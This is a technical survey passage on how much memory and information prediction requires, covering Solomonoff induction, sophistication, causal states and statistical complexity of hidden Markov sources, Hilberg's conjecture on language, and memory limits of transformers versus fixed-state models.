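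$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}\left[\sum_{x} \big(M_t(x) - \mu_t(x)\big)^2\right] \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Here $M_t(x)$ and $\mu_t(x)$ are the probabilities that M and the true source give to x as the next symbol at step t, and **E** is the average over sequences from the source. For a binary source of complexity 1,000, the right-hand side is about 693. The root-mean-square error in M's probability for a 1 can therefore be 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 steps. These steps can come at any time, so the bound doesn't guarantee a good prediction on any particular step.

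A predictor that knows the true probabilities still makes errors on a noisy source. If it makes E errors on average, M makes $E + O(\sqrt{E})$, according to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015). When E grows by a factor of 100, the bound on M's extra errors grows only by about a factor of 10.

M starts with no specific knowledge of the source, so it must learn about the source from the data. Chernov and colleagues explain that for binary sequences, a limit of about $K(\mu)$ errors is the best one can expect in general, because each symbol provides at most one bit of information about the source. With larger symbols, learning can be much faster. In one of their examples, every observation is the same random colour image of 512 by 512 pixels. The source has a complexity of about 6.3 million bits, so the standard bound allows millions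 of errors. But the first image contains all this information, and their refined bound allows only a constant number of errors.

Legg's theorem does not apply to M, which has a short definition and learns every computable sequence, because no program can compute M. One can estimate M's probability for a string by running all programs in parallel and adding a program's weight whenever its output begins with that string. The estimate rises towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how close it is. The prediction for the next symbol is a ratio of two such probabilities, so its estimate can go up and down before it settles. Leike and Hutter describe this procedure as an anytime algorithm, which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer of unknown accuracy.

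The flipping construction also proves that M is incomputable. If a program could compute M's predictions, another program could generate the sequence that always continues with the symbol to which M assigns the lower probability. M would give the first t symbols of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the sequence would be a computable source with some fixed weight w, so M would have to give every initial part of it a probability of at least w. With $w = 2^{-500}$, the two bounds contradict each other from the 501st symbol onwards.

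The theorem also applies to computable approximations to M. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) uses Putnam's argument to show that every such approximation gives probability zero to some computable infinite sequence, so none is guaranteed to converge for every computable source, as M is. A mixture over a limited list of sources can keep the bound on total loss for the sources on its list. With 1,024 sources of equal weight, its total loss is at most 10 bits more than that of the best one. The program can still be short if a simple rule generates the list. For the repeated block of 1,000 coin tosses, for instance, a mixture over all $2^{1000}$ possible blocks has a one-off loss of 1,000 bits, the same as the copying rule.

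### Separating structure from noise

Kolmogorov complexity counts a source's patterns and its random details together. A record of a million tosses of the 90 per cent coin has a complexity of about 470,000 bits, but almost all of those bits specify which tosses came up tails, and that doesn't help predict later tosses. *Sophistication* is a measure that is meant to count only the patterns.

It splits the description of a string into a program p and an input d, so that p prints the string when given d. The program holds the structure and the input holds the accidental details. Vitányi, in *Meaningful Information*, gives the example of astronomical observations, where p contains the law of gravity and d the measurement errors. In the version used by Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, the sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest p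 that meets two conditions:

- p halts on every input, not just on d.
- The two parts together are at most c bits longer than the shortest program for x, where c is a margin chosen in advance.

Without the first condition, p could always be "run the input as a program", with the shortest program for x as the input, and every string would have a sophistication near zero. The condition excludes this p because some inputs make it run forever.

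For the biased coin, p only needs a short rule and the number of heads, which takes at most 20 bits. A typical record of a fair coin has a sophistication near zero, since p can print its input. The repeated block also has a sophistication near zero, since p is "repeat the input" and the block counts as noise. A predictor may still have a lot to store when sophistication is low, because the copying rule has to keep the block in memory.

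Some strings consist almost entirely of structure. Vitányi proves that for every n, some string of length n has a sophistication greater than $n - \log_2 n - 2\log_2\log_2 n$, up to a constant. For a million-bit string, this bound is about 999,971 bits. Another example from Antunes and colleagues is a table that records, for every program shorter than n bits, whether it halts. The table has $2^n - 1$ entries but a complexity of only about n bits, roughly the same as n coin tosses, although unlike the tosses it has a very complicated structure.

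Highly sophisticated strings exist, but nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain level. This follows from a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about complexity. Given a system of axioms that proves only true statements, one can write a program that searches all its proofs for one showing that some specific string has a complexity above a million bits, and then prints that string. The program needs about 20 bits to specify the number one million, plus a fixed amount of code, which might bring it to a few thousand bits. If the search succeeded, this short program would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, so the proof can't exist.

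A string's sophistication can't exceed its complexity by more than a constant, so a proof of high sophistication would also be a proof of high complexity. Finzi and colleagues note that the limit on what one can prove is often no more than a few thousand bits, while the largest AI models have encoded terabytes of information. Upper limits on complexity are easier to prove, since the length of any program that prints the string is one. Legg uses the same kind of search to prove that, above some value of n, nobody can prove that any particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n. He estimates this value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

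Sophistication also depends heavily on the margin c. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, increasing c by a small multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. For a million-bit string of this kind, the sophistication drops by at least 750,000 bits, so it makes little sense to give a string's sophistication without the margin.

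Finally, the definition puts no limit on how long p can run. Antunes and colleagues show that a highly sophisticated string takes an extremely long time to print from any program close to the shortest in length. Their result implies that if such a program can print a million-bit string in fewer than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps, the string's sophistication is at most a modest multiple of 20 bits, provided that c is a similar multiple. Many things that look complicated therefore have little structure by this measure. Finzi and colleagues give the example of two fluids mixing. The patterns are intricate, but with unlimited computation, a short program could reproduce them from the laws of motion and suitable random starting conditions. A forecaster with limited computation might have to learn much more about the patterns themselves.

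## The memory that exact prediction requires

Solomonoff's predictor can reread the whole past before each prediction. A predictor that works through a long sequence one symbol at a time usually carries forward only a summary of the past. Each source has a smallest summary that allows predictions as accurate as those made from the whole past, and computational mechanics, which Crutchfield and other physicists have developed since the late 1980s, gives its size. This summary can be larger than the source's memory, and for many simple sources it is infinite.

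### Sources with hidden states

A *hidden Markov model* is a source that moves at random among a fixed set of states and emits a symbol with each move. Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator Epsilon-Machines*, specify such a source with a table that gives, for each state, the probability of every combination of symbol and next state. The table for a source with two states and two symbols has at most eight numbers. An observer may know the whole table but sees only the symbols, not the states.

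A simple example is the golden mean process, which never emits two zeros in a row. It is named for the golden ratio, which is roughly the factor by which the number of allowed strings grows with each extra symbol. In state A, it emits a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, moving to B after a 0 and staying in A after a 1. In state B, it always emits a 1 and returns to A. Half of its steps from A lead to B, and each visit to B lasts one step, so it spends 2/3 of its time in A and 1/3 in B. The state is always A after a 1 and B after a 0, so an observer can identify it from the last symbol alone.

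### Causal states

A predictor does not need to distinguish between two pasts that lead to the same predictions. A *causal state* is a class of pasts that all give the same probabilities for the whole future. The fair coin has a single causal state, because nothing in its past changes the odds. The alternating source and the golden mean process each have two, one for pasts that end in 1 and one for pasts that end in 0.

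Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that knowing the causal state is enough to predict any stretch of the future as well as knowing the entire past. They also proved that no other way of sorting pasts into memory states achieves this accuracy with lower entropy. Any other way that matches both the accuracy and the entropy sorts pasts into the same classes, except perhaps for pasts whose total probability is zero.

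Causal states have the lowest entropy of any memory that predicts as accurately as they do. A memory state that mixes pasts from two causal states has to average two different predictions, which makes it less accurate on at least some stretch of the future. Every memory state in an equally accurate predictor must therefore lie inside one causal state. Such a predictor can only split causal states into smaller pieces, which raises the entropy.

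The golden mean process shows both kinds of waste. If a predictor merges the two states, its best option is to give 0 a probability of 1/3 every time, and its loss rises from 0.667 to 0.918 bits per symbol. (The lower figure is the entropy rate, since the next symbol carries 1 bit of surprise in state A and none in B.) If it instead remembers the last two symbols, it must distinguish the endings 11, 01 and 10, each of which occurs a third of the time. This takes $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits of memory and doesn't improve the predictions.

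The *statistical complexity* C is the entropy of the causal states, and so the least memory that exact prediction needs on average. For the golden mean process, it is

$$C = \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac13\log_2 3 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits}.$$

For the coin, the alternation and the repeated block, C agrees with the memory given in the first section. For the repeated block, C is the memory of the storing predictor if the block is fixed, and of the copying predictor if the source draws a new block each time it starts.

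Because C is an average, it can be lower than the storage a single predictor needs. A device that holds one state of the golden mean process needs a full bit, and the storage per state approaches 0.918 bits only when many such records are compressed together.

The definition refers to the whole future because a predictor has to keep predicting after the next symbol. For example, suppose a source repeats 001 endlessly. Guessing only the next symbol requires knowing whether it is a 1, which is a distinction between two classes with an entropy of 0.918 bits. But a predictor that stored only this distinction could not keep it up to date. After a 0, its memory would not distinguish the first 0 from the second, so it could not determine whether a 0 or a 1 comes next. It needs to track all three positions, which takes 1.585 bits.

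C leaves out the other kinds of capacity. It does not count the bits needed to write down the states and their probabilities because, as Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) point out in *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics*, it is not a description length. Their theorems assume that the exact probabilities are available, that symbols and time steps are discrete, and that the source is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time. They consider stationarity the hardest assumption to remove. A predictor of a source with drifting statistics, such as a language over several centuries, may need extra memory to track the drift.

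### Why memory exceeds predictive information

The *predictive information* E is the mutual information between the past and the future. It might seem that a predictor needs to store just these E bits, since they are everything that the past reveals about the future. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that E is only a lower bound. The causal state S keeps all the information in the past that bears on the future, so

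$$E = I(S;\text{future}) = H(S) - H(S\,|\,\text{future}) = C - H(S\,|\,\text{future}).$$

Entropy is never negative, so E is at most C. The two are equal only if someone who saw the entire future could work out the present causal state from it.

For the golden mean process, the future often does not determine the current state. If the next symbol is 0, the state must have been A. If it is 1, which happens two thirds of the time, A and B are equally likely, because each contributes 1/3 to the probability of a 1. Either state leads to A after a 1, so later symbols cannot distinguish them. On average, this leaves 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the state, so E = 0.9183 − 0.6667 = 0.2516 bits. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) gives the exact values as $C = \log_2 3 - \frac23$ and $E = \log_2 3 - \frac43$.

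Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so E can also be calculated as the drop in uncertainty about the next symbol when the last one is known. That uncertainty falls from 0.9183 to 0.6667 bits, which gives the same figure.

Only about 27 per cent of what the exact predictor stores is information about the future, yet it cannot drop the rest. It must store whether the last symbol was a 0 or a 1 to give the next symbol the right probabilities. If the next symbol is a 1, the distinction no longer matters for later predictions, but that symbol cannot be predicted with certainty.

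A similar source has no such overhead. The even process emits ones only in blocks of even length, separated by zeros. After an even number of ones since the last 0, it emits either symbol with probability 1/2, and after an odd number it always emits a 1. Its two causal states (even and odd) have the same shares as those of the golden mean process, so both sources have the same C and the same entropy rate. But here the future determines the state, because the number of ones before the next 0 has the same parity as the count so far. E therefore equals C, at 0.918 bits. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) note in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* that no fixed number of past symbols is enough to predict the even process exactly, since a run of ones can be longer than any window. A predictor that updates its state with each symbol still needs only to track whether the count is even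 or odd.

The gap between C and E can be far larger. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (Tan, Terno and colleagues, 2014) describes a coin in a box that someone shakes at every step, turning the coin over with probability q. If q is 0.51, each result depends very slightly on the last one, so an exact predictor must remember the last result. C is therefore 1 bit, but E is only 0.0003 bits, and remembering the last result reduces the loss per symbol by the same small amount. If q is exactly 0.5, C drops to zero.

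Quantum memory can reduce this overhead. An ordinary memory has to keep two causal states fully distinct even if their futures are nearly the same. Tan and colleagues describe quantum models that store such states as overlapping quantum states, which no measurement can always tell apart. These models still produce the right probabilities. For the shaken coin with q = 0.51, the quantum model needs about 0.0015 bits instead of 1. For the golden mean process, it needs about 0.55 bits, which is between E and C. Tan and colleagues left open whether even smaller quantum models exist.

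### A predictor with more memory than its source

In all the sources so far, an observer who knows the current state and sees the next symbol also knows the next state. Without this property, an exact predictor can need more memory than the source. The standard example has two states:

- In state A, the source emits a 1 and then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability.
- In state B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and moves to A, again with equal probability.

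At each step, the source has a one-half chance of leaving its current state, so it spends half its time in each state, and its state holds exactly 1 bit. But when the source emits a 1 from state A, an observer can't tell whether it stayed in A or moved to B, because the coin toss that decides this does not affect the output.

The best an observer can do is to keep a *belief state*, which consists of the probabilities of the hidden states given the data so far. Each 0 makes the belief certain again, because the source is always in A afterwards. Suppose that n ones have followed the last 0. For the source still to be in A, it must have chosen to stay there n times, which has probability $1/2^n$. It can also have moved to B at any of the n steps. Each of these paths has probability $1/2^n$ as well, because every step, whether in A or in B, involves one choice with probability 1/2. The total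 for B is thus $n/2^n$, and

$$P(B\,|\,n) = \frac{n/2^n}{1/2^n + n/2^n} = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The source emits a 0 only from B, and does so half the time it is there, so the probability that the next symbol is 0 is $n/(2(n+1))$. This probability is different for every n, so no two values of n can share a causal state. The exact predictor therefore needs infinitely many states, even though the source has only two.

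Its average memory is still finite because long runs of ones are rare. A 0 occurs on a quarter of all steps, and at least n ones follow it with probability $(n+1)/2^n$, the sum of the two probabilities above. The predictor is therefore in state n for a fraction $w_n = (n+1)/2^{n+2}$ of the time.

| Ones since the last 0 | Probability of B | Probability that the next symbol is 0 | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
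| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0.078 |

The run has reached ten or more only 0.6 per cent of the time. The entropy of these shares is

$$C = \sum_n w_n\log_2\frac{1}{w_n} = \sum_n w_n(n+2) - \sum_n w_n\log_2(n+1).$$

The average of n is 2, so the first sum is 4. The second sum is about 1.289, which gives C ≈ 2.711 bits. *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States* reports the same value, 2.71147 bits. Barnett and Crutchfield warn that using the two-state description to measure the memory would give 1 bit, which is too low.

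Most of the predictor's extra memory concerns the past alone. In any hidden Markov model, the past can influence the future only through the current hidden state, so E cannot exceed the entropy of that state, which is 1 bit here. A run of ones with a ones before the present and b after it has probability $(a+b)/2^{a+b+3}$, and E, the mutual information between a and b, is only about 0.15 bits. The exact predictor therefore stores about 18 times as much information as the past contains about the future.

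Even with this memory, the predictor's average loss is 0.678 bits per symbol, the entropy rate of the source. Someone who could see the hidden state would face no uncertainty in A and 1 bit in B, for an average loss of only 0.5 bits per symbol.

A predictor needs at least as much average memory as the smallest generator, because the causal states and their transition probabilities form a hidden Markov model that generates the same data. This example shows that it can need more. The predictor's program is still tiny, about as short as the source's, because it only has to count the ones since the last 0 and apply the formula $n/(2(n+1))$, where $n$ is that count.

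Someone who has data from this source but not its table of probabilities will underestimate the memory required. *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) estimates C by fitting models with one to five states. It predicts that the estimates will rise with the amount of data, because longer sequences contain longer runs and so reveal more of the infinitely many states.

### Sources that need unlimited memory

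In the last example, each 0 lets the predictor forget everything before it. Many sources have no such symbol. In *Ambiguity Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) study a source that has two hidden states and emits triangles, circles and squares. In one version, the source changes state with probability 1/4 at each step and then emits a symbol. In the first state, the symbol is a triangle with probability α, and in the second, it is a circle with probability α. In each state, the other two symbols are equally likely.

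If α = 0.6, the other two symbols have probability 0.2 each. Suppose the predictor initially gives each state a probability of 50 per cent. A triangle raises the probability of the first state to 75 per cent. The source may then change state, which lowers the probability to 62.5 per cent before the next symbol arrives. A second triangle would raise it to 83 per cent, a square would leave it at 62.5 per cent, and a circle would lower it to 36 per cent. None of these symbols erases the effect of the earlier ones, so the number of possible beliefs keeps growing with the length of the past. Different beliefs also give different probabilities for the next symbol, so an exact predictor has to distinguish them.

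For sources of this kind, the causal states are typically uncountable, meaning that no infinite list could contain them all, and C diverges. This can happen with very small generators. In Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, it is the usual case for hidden Markov models in which the state and symbol do not determine the next state. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) gives the example of mess3, a source with three states and uncountably many causal states. (Researchers have since found belief states of this kind inside trained transformers, as a later section describes.)

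How fast the memory grows depends on how much information the predictor can discard. Each new symbol adds $h$ bits on average, where $h$ is the entropy rate. When different pasts lead to the same belief, the predictor can discard the information that distinguishes them. Jurgens and Crutchfield call the average rate of this loss the *ambiguity rate*, $h_a$, so the memory grows by $h - h_a$ bits per symbol. For the two-state source with the 2.71-bit predictor, the zeros remove information as fast as new symbols add it, at 0.678 bits per symbol, so the memory stays the same on average. If no two pasts lead to the same belief, $h_a$ is zero, and storing exact beliefs takes as much memory as storing the whole past.

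An infinite C cannot distinguish one such source from another. Jurgens and Crutchfield therefore measure how the memory grows with the precision of the beliefs. They divide the space of possible beliefs into cells of width ε and compute the entropy H(ε) of the cell that contains the current belief. The *statistical complexity dimension* is

$$d = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\frac{H(\varepsilon)}{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

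Once the cells are small, halving their width takes about d more bits of memory. If d is 0.5, making a predictor's beliefs a thousand times as precise takes about 5 more bits. The dimension d is zero if finitely many causal states suffice, and also for the source with the 2.71-bit predictor. For a generator with N states, d is at most N − 1, because the N state probabilities add up to 1, so only N − 1 of them can vary freely. Predicting a three-state source can therefore take up to 2 more bits for each halving.

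For the source with triangles, squares and circles, Jurgens and Crutchfield calculate a dimension of about 1 over much of the range of α, the most that a two-state generator allows. At α = 1/3 the dimension drops abruptly to zero. All three symbols are then equally likely in both states, so the source is equivalent to a fair three-sided die and the predictor needs no memory.

An observer's beliefs about a source can form a complicated set even when prediction needs no memory. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe a two-state generator that emits two symbols with equal probability whatever its state, although each symbol changes the odds of which state comes next. An observer's beliefs about the hidden state form a Cantor set, the fractal left after removing the middle third of a line segment, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on without end. Each symbol adds 1 bit and shrinks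 the range of beliefs to a third, so the set has dimension $1/\log_2 3 \approx 0.63$. But all these beliefs give the same prediction, a fair coin flip, so there is only one causal state, C is zero, and the predictor is simpler than the generator. Jurgens and Crutchfield consider such cases rare and easy to detect by checking whether different beliefs lead to different predictions.

Where C diverges, the predictor's program can still be short. It has to contain the source's table of probabilities and a rule for updating beliefs. The rule multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of each move from it that fits the new symbol, adds up the results for each next state, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The program is only slightly longer than one that generates the data from the same table. Unlimited memory is needed only to store the digits of the beliefs, so a predictor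 with finite memory has to round them.

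## The memory that approximate prediction requires

A predictor can limit its memory by rounding its beliefs or, more crudely, by keeping only the last few symbols. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved that keeping only the last few symbols works well on average whenever the past and the future share little information. A source that needs infinite memory for exact prediction may need only a hundred symbols for a good approximation. In language, however, the shared information seems to keep growing with the length of the text, which makes the memory requirement harder to determine.

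### Predicting from a short window

The *excess loss* of a predictor is the number of bits per symbol by which its loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor, which knows the source and sees the whole past. If the mutual information between the past and the future is I bits, the best predictor that sees only the last ℓ symbols has an average excess loss of at most I/ℓ. The best predictor with a window of I/e symbols therefore has an average excess loss of at most e.

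In a hidden Markov model with n states, I is at most $\log_2 n$, the largest possible entropy of the current state. With 1,024 states, I is at most 10 bits, and a window of 100 symbols has an excess loss of at most 0.1 bits. The bound doesn't depend on how long the effect of the starting state lasts.

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information, which counts shared information one symbol at a time. Take any ℓ consecutive symbols and call everything before them the past. Then

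$$I \ge I(\text{past};x_1\ldots x_\ell) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} I(\text{past};x_t\,|\,x_1\ldots x_{t-1}).$$

The term for $x_t$ is the excess loss, at that symbol, of a predictor that uses only the symbols since the block began. A predictor with a window of ℓ symbols uses all of these and some earlier ones, so its excess loss is no larger. Its excess losses over the block's ℓ symbols therefore add up to at most I bits, an average of at most I/ℓ per symbol. Intuitively, if a symbol is surprising only because the predictor lacks information about the earlier past, the symbol provides some of that information.

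Exact prediction of the source of triangles, circles and squares from the last section requires unlimited memory. But the source has only two hidden states, so I is at most 1 bit. A window of 100 symbols, which takes at most 159 bits to store, keeps the excess loss to 0.01 bits. Sharan and colleagues point out that exact prediction can require a memory exponentially larger than I, so a small memory is enough here only if some error is acceptable.

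The repeated block shows that the bound can be nearly exact. If the source draws a new block of 1,000 coin tosses each time it starts and then repeats it, the past and the future share 1,000 bits. A window of 999 symbols is one symbol too short to include the symbol to copy, so the excess loss is 1 bit, and the bound is 1,000/999 bits. A window of 1,000 symbols reduces the excess loss to zero. Sharan and colleagues also prove that for some hidden Markov models, no window shorter than a constant times $\log n/e$ is enough.

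### Learning costs and rare errors

A predictor that needs little memory can still be hard to learn. The obvious method is to record what followed each possible window, but with two symbols and a window of length 100, this takes a table with $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. Someone who has a description of the source doesn't need the table, because they can apply the short belief-updating rule from the last section to the 100 symbols.

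Learning that description from data is the hard part. A source with 1,024 states and two symbols has about a million parameters, and with unlimited computation, a roughly proportional number of observations would be enough to learn it. Sharan and colleagues show that for some sources with large alphabets, any efficient algorithm needs an amount of data exponential in the window length. This result assumes that a class of constraint problems is as hard as computer scientists believe. For small alphabets, they derive a similar requirement for time or data from the difficulty of learning parities (whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones) from noisy examples. Their hard sources are very sensitive to corrupted symbols, so natural data may be easier to learn.

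The average loss can also be low when a few errors are large. An average excess loss of 0.1 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols totals 100 bits, which could come from ten symbols at 10 bits each. On those ten, the window predictor might assign a probability of one in a thousand to a symbol to which the ideal predictor assigns probability one. Sharan and colleagues therefore regard their theorem as partly a negative result about average loss, which depends heavily on how well a model predicts common words such as "the". They suggest scoring predictions only at selected points, or giving rarer symbols more weight.

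Trained language models show the same effect. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) compared an ordinary transformer with four models that use linear attention, a variant that compresses the past into a state of fixed size. All five had about 340 million parameters. On the 1.7 per cent of tokens that completed a rare pair already seen in the context, the fixed-state models' loss was 0.17 to 0.32 bits higher than the transformer's. On the other tokens, the difference ranged from −0.03 to 0.06 bits. Even the largest gap on the rare pairs adds only about 0.005 bits to the average loss.

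### How predictive information grows

The bound I/ℓ is useful only if I is finite. Bialek and colleagues study predictive information, the information that T symbols carry about the entire future. They find that as T increases, it can stay bounded, grow logarithmically or grow as a power of T.

"Predictability, Complexity, and Learning" illustrates the three cases with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. When only neighbouring spins interact, with a fixed strength, only the last spin helps predict the next, so the predictive information is bounded. When the strength changes at random every 400,000 spins, a longer stretch gives a better estimate of the current strength, and predictive information grows logarithmically with the stretch's length. When spins at all distances interact, with strengths that also change, longer stretches reveal ever weaker interactions,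 and predictive information grows as a power law.

For a source with K unknown parameters, the predictive information in T observations is about $\frac K2\log_2 T$ bits. The observations typically fix each parameter to within about $1/\sqrt T$, which distinguishes about $\sqrt T$ values and so provides about $\frac12\log_2 T$ bits. A million tosses of a coin of unknown bias provide about 10 bits about later tosses, and a million observations of a source with 1,000 parameters provide about 10,000. Again, an exact predictor stores more. For the coin, it records the number of heads, which takes about 20 bits if all biases are equally likely at the start, because all numbers from zero to a million are then equally likely.

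Bialek and colleagues also show that the excess loss with N symbols of context is the slope of the predictive information at N. The growth class therefore determines how much extra context a model needs to improve its predictions.

| Predictive information | Excess loss with N symbols | Context needed to halve the excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | falls faster than 1/N | depends on the source |
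| $\frac K2\log_2 N$ | about 0.72 K/N bits | 2 times as much |
| proportional to $N^{0.5}$ | proportional to $N^{-0.5}$ | 4 times as much |
| proportional to $N^{0.8}$ | proportional to $N^{-0.2}$ | 32 times as much |

### Hilberg's conjecture about language

In 1990, Hilberg reinterpreted Shannon's guessing experiments as evidence of a power law. According to Dębowski (2011), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, he saw about a dozen data points lying roughly on a line and conjectured that the entropy of n characters of text is proportional to $\sqrt n$. This would make the entropy rate of language zero, so that with enough context the next character would become almost certain. Later researchers have mostly studied a weaker version, in which the entropy is $hn + An^\beta$ for some entropy rate h and an exponent β between 0 and 1. The linear term cancels out of the information that two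 adjacent blocks share:

$$H(n)+H(n)-H(2n) = (2-2^\beta)\,A\,n^\beta.$$

Estimates of β vary widely. Hilberg's value of 0.5 came from contexts of at most 100 characters. *On Hilberg's Law and Its Links with Guiraud's Law* reports fits of about 1/2 for texts and 1/4 for classical music. It also explains that direct estimates are possible only for short blocks, because measuring an entropy of H bits takes a sample of about $2^H$ symbols. At one bit per character, a block of 100 characters would need about $10^{30}$ symbols.

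Compression programs can handle much longer texts. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives an exponent of about 0.8 from PPM, a compressor that predicts each symbol from what followed similar contexts earlier in the text. The exponent is similar across very different languages. Other compressors have given values up to about 0.95.

However, a compressor's own learning can be mistaken for structure in the text. *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) notes that estimates from Lempel–Ziv compression grow roughly as a power law even for a source with a few parameters, whose true growth is logarithmic. Another code produced a power law for natural language but not for such a source. But *A Preadapted Universal Switch Distribution for Testing Hilberg's Conjecture* (2013) points out that such methods provide only upper bounds on the exponent, so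 the lower bound needed to confirm the conjecture was still missing.

Simple rules can produce a power law, so finding one in language would not prove that its rules are complicated either. Dębowski's *Santa Fe process* has an endless list of random bits, fixed at the start. Each token consists of a number k, drawn at random with large numbers rarer than small ones, and the kth bit on the list. The bit is unpredictable when k first appears, but a predictor that remembers the bit can predict it whenever k appears again. The rule for using the remembered bits fits on one line, but if the probability of k is proportional to $k^{-1.25}$, the number of bits to remember after T tokens grows as $T^{0.8}$, or about 250-fold from a thousand tokens to a million.

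Dębowski interprets the bits as facts that texts mention repeatedly. If all texts share the same facts, a trained model can store them in its weights instead of its memory, as with the repeated block. Only facts that differ from one text to another, such as the names of a novel's characters, require memory that grows as the model reads.

### Measuring language with language models

*L2M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) used large language models to estimate how much information the two parts of a passage share. One estimator compares a model's loss on the second part with and without the first part in its context. The other compares the loss after the correct first part with the loss after the first part of an unrelated passage. With Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both estimates grew as a power of the passage's length over thousands of tokens, on Wikipedia and on books published before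 1919. When the two parts had unequal lengths, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. DeepSeek V3 Base and the smaller Llama 3.1 70B gave lower estimates for long passages, but these still suggested a power law.

This method is partly circular. A model's loss is an upper bound on the entropy, but the difference between two losses doesn't bound the shared information in either direction. Chen and colleagues argue that their exponents are too low because models use distant context imperfectly, and they explain DeepSeek's lower figures in the same way. That is plausible, but there is no independent standard to check it against. Memorisation could cause the opposite error. If a model has memorised a book in training, the first half might identify the book and make the second half easy to predict. Scheibner and colleagues included dated news articles in their study, which reduces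 this risk because such articles can postdate a model's training.

As a check that requires no language model, Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters in web text. They found that characters thousands of positions apart still share a little information. But pair counts cannot establish the growth class. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sequence that repeats one random token forever. Distant tokens share as much information as neighbours do, yet a predictor has to remember only one token. They also constructed two artificial sources whose pairwise information declines in the same way. When they measured whole blocks, they found power-law growth in one source and logarithmic growth in the other.

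The evidence for a power law in the measured range is fairly good, but extending the law to much longer texts is an extrapolation. Scheibner and colleagues mention another possible explanation for the slow fall in loss, which is that each text has some hidden property, such as its topic, that becomes clearer as the text goes on. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) similarly attributes the fall to uncertainty about the text's effective grammar. If a fixed number of parameters described these hidden properties, the predictive information would eventually grow only logarithmically.

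### The L2M condition

If the information shared between the two halves of a passage of length L grows as $L^\beta$, a model that captures all of it needs a state that grows at least as fast. Chen and colleagues call this requirement the *long-context language modelling (L2M) condition*. Apart from the current token, everything the model uses from the first half must pass through its stored state, so its predictions cannot reflect more shared information than the state can hold.

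The number of entries a transformer stores grows in proportion to L, which is faster than $L^\beta$, so it meets the condition without changing size. A recurrent model with a fixed state must eventually fail to meet it, unless its developers use larger models for longer texts. Chen and colleagues stress that the condition is necessary for capturing long-range dependencies but does not guarantee good predictions.

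A fixed-size state may not become too small until passages are very long. One of the paper's fits, $2.01\,L^{0.79}$ nats for a passage of $L$ tokens, gives about 2,000 bits at 4,096 tokens. A state of a thousand 32-bit numbers could in principle hold 32,000 bits, which the fit does not reach until about 130,000 tokens, though in practice networks use their states far less efficiently. The condition also requires the model to capture all the shared information, which is not necessary for a low average loss. In the 4,096-token example, completely forgetting the first part would raise the loss by over half a bit per token, but this increase shrinks as passages get longer.

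Chen and colleagues tested the condition on artificial data with a known power law, for which they could calculate the excess loss. GPT-2 transformers had about the same excess loss at all lengths up to 4,096 tokens. Small Mamba models got worse as the length increased, and only much larger ones did about as well as GPT-2. On the old books, a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million were about equally good early in a passage, but GPT-2 was better later on. A GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters was worse than a Mamba model with 790 million at the start of a passage but about as good by the end. These results fit the condition, though Chen and colleagues note that a larger Mamba model can still take less compute to run than a smaller transformer.

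### What fixed-state models can recall

The counting argument by Jelassi and colleagues (2024) proves that a fixed state cannot reproduce a random string with more bits than the state holds. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how close trained networks come to this limit, using lists of random key–value pairs. The model reads the list, then sees some of the keys again and has to give their values. The pairs are new each time, so the weights cannot store them.

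With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a network with a state of S numbers could retrieve about S/32 pairs. Each value was one of 4,096 tokens, or 12 bits, so the network recalled less than 0.4 bits per number in its state. Accuracy declined gradually as the list got longer. At a fixed state size, varying the parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million made little difference, so extra weights could not replace memory in this task.

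A state as large as one layer's in their language models should therefore hold about 3,600 pairs. After training on the task, a single layer of this size retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs from a context of 16,000 tokens. With ordinary language training, however, a linear-attention model did not reliably learn to copy text from its context, though a comparable transformer did. Lindqvist and Orvieto then changed the last fifth of training, repeating sentences within the context and giving more weight to tokens that distant text helps to predict. With this change, the linear-attention model matched a normally trained transformer on rare pairs seen at least 512 tokens earlier, but became slightly worse at general language modelling.

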